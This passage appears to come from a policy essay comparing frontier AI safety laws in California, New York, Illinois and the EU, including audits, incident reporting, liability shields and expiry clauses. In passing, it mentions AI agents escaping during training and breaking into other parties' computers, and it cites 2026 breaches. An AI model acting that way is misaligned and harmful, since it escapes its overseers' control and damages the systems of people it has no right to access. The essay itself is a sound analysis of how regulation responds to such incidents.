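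More basically, the reward depends on unsettled law. If courts decide that developers owe nothing to the victims of misuse, as OpenAI argues in the Florida State University case, protection from those suits would be worthless and few developers would pay for certification. If courts are strict, developers would be eager to get certified, but victims would lose valuable claims. Ball suggests a compromise in which full protection applies only below some limit, such as $500 million in damage. Above that limit, courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Developers would then keep more of their incentive to prevent the worst harms.

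### What existing laws require

Legislatures have mostly chosen disclosure duties so far.

| Law | Timing | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's transparency act | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Similar duties, 72 hours to report, and a yearly independent audit |
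| California's SB 813 | January 2027, with criteria due by January 2028 | The state designates expert auditors, but no developer has to hire one |
| California's AB 1405 | January 2029 | Auditors must register and meet standards of independence |
| European Union's AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Developers of the riskiest models assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |

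Nolan (2025) reported in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* that California's act also protects whistleblowers. Illinois copied much of that act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built on the same template, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework".

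Congress has not passed a federal AI safety law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would keep advanced AI systems off the market unless their developers took part in a federal testing program. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the bill had not become law when Illinois enacted its own law in July 2026, and the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers.

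Illinois's 72-hour deadline is less of an improvement than it looks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the Senate passed it, defines a critical safety incident much as California does, so it would probably not have covered the Medicare breach either. The report also goes to the state, not the victim, as in California. Two other provisions may help more. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must also not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks.

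The Illinois audits partly close the verification gap. The auditor can see unredacted documents, must have no financial interest in the developer, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. The developer publishes a redacted report within 30 days. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer complied with the act, which means following its own framework. This is also the main weakness of the audits under the White House Accord. The audit would reveal more if the auditor also had to say whether the framework's safeguards withstand skilled testers.

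Governor Newsom signed California's two newer laws on September 9, 2026. SB 813 resembles Ball's proposal without its main reward. Its sponsor was Fathom, which Andrew Freedman runs and where Ball was a fellow, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The January 2026 version would have created a state commission, but the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the work to an existing agency. A developer sued over a harm can point to an audit under the law's standards, but the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's own office, calls the framework voluntary. Developers may still use it if customers or insurers ask for a designated auditor.

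AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors from conducting audits needed to comply with state law. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version, summarized in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), prohibits them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they work on the audit. An auditor who hopes to join a developer soon after the audit therefore still has a reason to please it, though the law's general ban on conflicts of interest might cover obvious cases.

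Little is known about the effects of any of these laws. California's act was in force throughout the 2026 breaches, but the leading developers had published safety frameworks before it required them, so its effect is hard to separate from what they would have done anyway. The European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for only about four months. Its fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

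### Evidence of government failure

Ball argues in detail that a central AI regulator would do badly. He expects developers to influence it because they know more than its staff. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could also lobby it to protect their jobs from AI. He cites a Nevada bill that would require a licensed professional to review AI's work. Even a good regulator might lack money. The American agency that enforces export controls on AI chips has often had support from both parties, but Ball reports that it remained underfunded and relied on outdated computer systems.

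Much of this is predicted from how other regulators have behaved, since the United States has no central AI regulator of this kind. It is still a good reason to prefer narrow powers and secure funding. Illinois addresses the funding problem by letting its agency charge large developers for the cost of administering the law.

AI rules have become outdated quickly. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act treated AI much like other products with particular uses, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Several early laws and proposals covered only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Ball notes that many of these thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from training after the main run. Illinois counts that additional computing, which shows that lawmakers can learn.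 But its threshold of 10²⁶ operations will become easier to reach as computing gets cheaper, and a small company could build a dangerous model below it.

Illinois limits the burden on small companies by applying its framework and audit duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This creates a new gap, because a start-up with less revenue could train an equally dangerous model and avoid both duties. The penalties may also be too small to matter to the largest companies. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, about what OpenAI earned every ten minutes in September 2026.

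There is no good estimate of what all these laws cost developers. California's agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year running the July 2025 version of AB 1405, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 20 auditors covered that through fees, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford this more easily than a university group that is better at testing models. Registration could then protect established auditors from competition, which is a form of capture even if AI developers aren't involved.

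The clearest problem in Europe is that the scope of the duty to report serious incidents is uncertain. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that the law doesn't cover an agent that escapes during training. However, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, which suggests that duties can apply before release. It is also unclear whether a break-in that causes little lasting damage counts as serious. A cautious developer may report too much while a bolder one reports nothing, and the rule would then put the more open developer at a disadvantage, as voluntary disclosure already does. Lawmakers could fix this by listing unauthorized access to someone else's computers as a reportable event, whether or not the model is on the market.

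Private governance has these problems too. Hadfield accepts that private regulators could also be captured, and claims only that the risk is probably no higher than with public ones. SB 813 requires working groups on standards to include engineers from competing AI companies. Officials need the engineers' expertise, but the companies have an interest in standards they already meet.

The evidence of government failure therefore counts most against broad, permanent rules that specify technical methods, and much less against a duty to tell a victim about a break-in within 72 hours, because the next model will not make that duty outdated.

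### Review dates and expiry clauses

Lawmakers can limit the damage from a mistaken rule by deciding in advance when to reconsider it. A review date requires someone to examine how the rule has worked, but the rule continues if nobody acts on the findings. An expiry clause ends the rule on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, which shifts the burden of proof from the rule's critics to its supporters.

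Existing laws tend to require reviews. The text that the Illinois Senate passed requires the state's agency, every year starting in 2029, to report on reported incidents and recommend any changes to the act. SB 813 requires California's agency to review its criteria regularly but sets no expiry date for the law.

An expiry date has to leave enough time to gather evidence. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, so a law that expired at the start of 2030 would produce at most two rounds. Developers might also spend those years lobbying against renewal instead of building good compliance systems. Five years would allow three or four rounds before lawmakers had to decide whether to renew the law, though the technology could be very different by then. Lawmakers could require an earlier review of the technical thresholds, which become outdated fastest.

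Expiry dates are riskier for rules that guard against irreversible harm, because a divided legislature could let a useful rule lapse by accident. Lawmakers could let the most burdensome duties expire and make the lighter ones permanent. For example, the requirement for approval before release might end after three years unless lawmakers renewed it, while incident reporting continued. If the approval requirement lapsed, officials would still receive the information they needed to judge whether to restore it.

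A review can measure a rule's effect only if someone recorded what happened before the rule began. Comparing states will not help much, since the same few developers operate in all of them. Illinois could ask developers now how long they take to discover and report unauthorized access, and how many of their main safety claims an outsider has tested, then ask again after two rounds of audits. If neither figure improved, lawmakers would have a reason to redesign the audits or drop them. If auditors kept finding serious failures that developers then ignored, a power to order repairs would be the smallest measure that could close the remaining gap.
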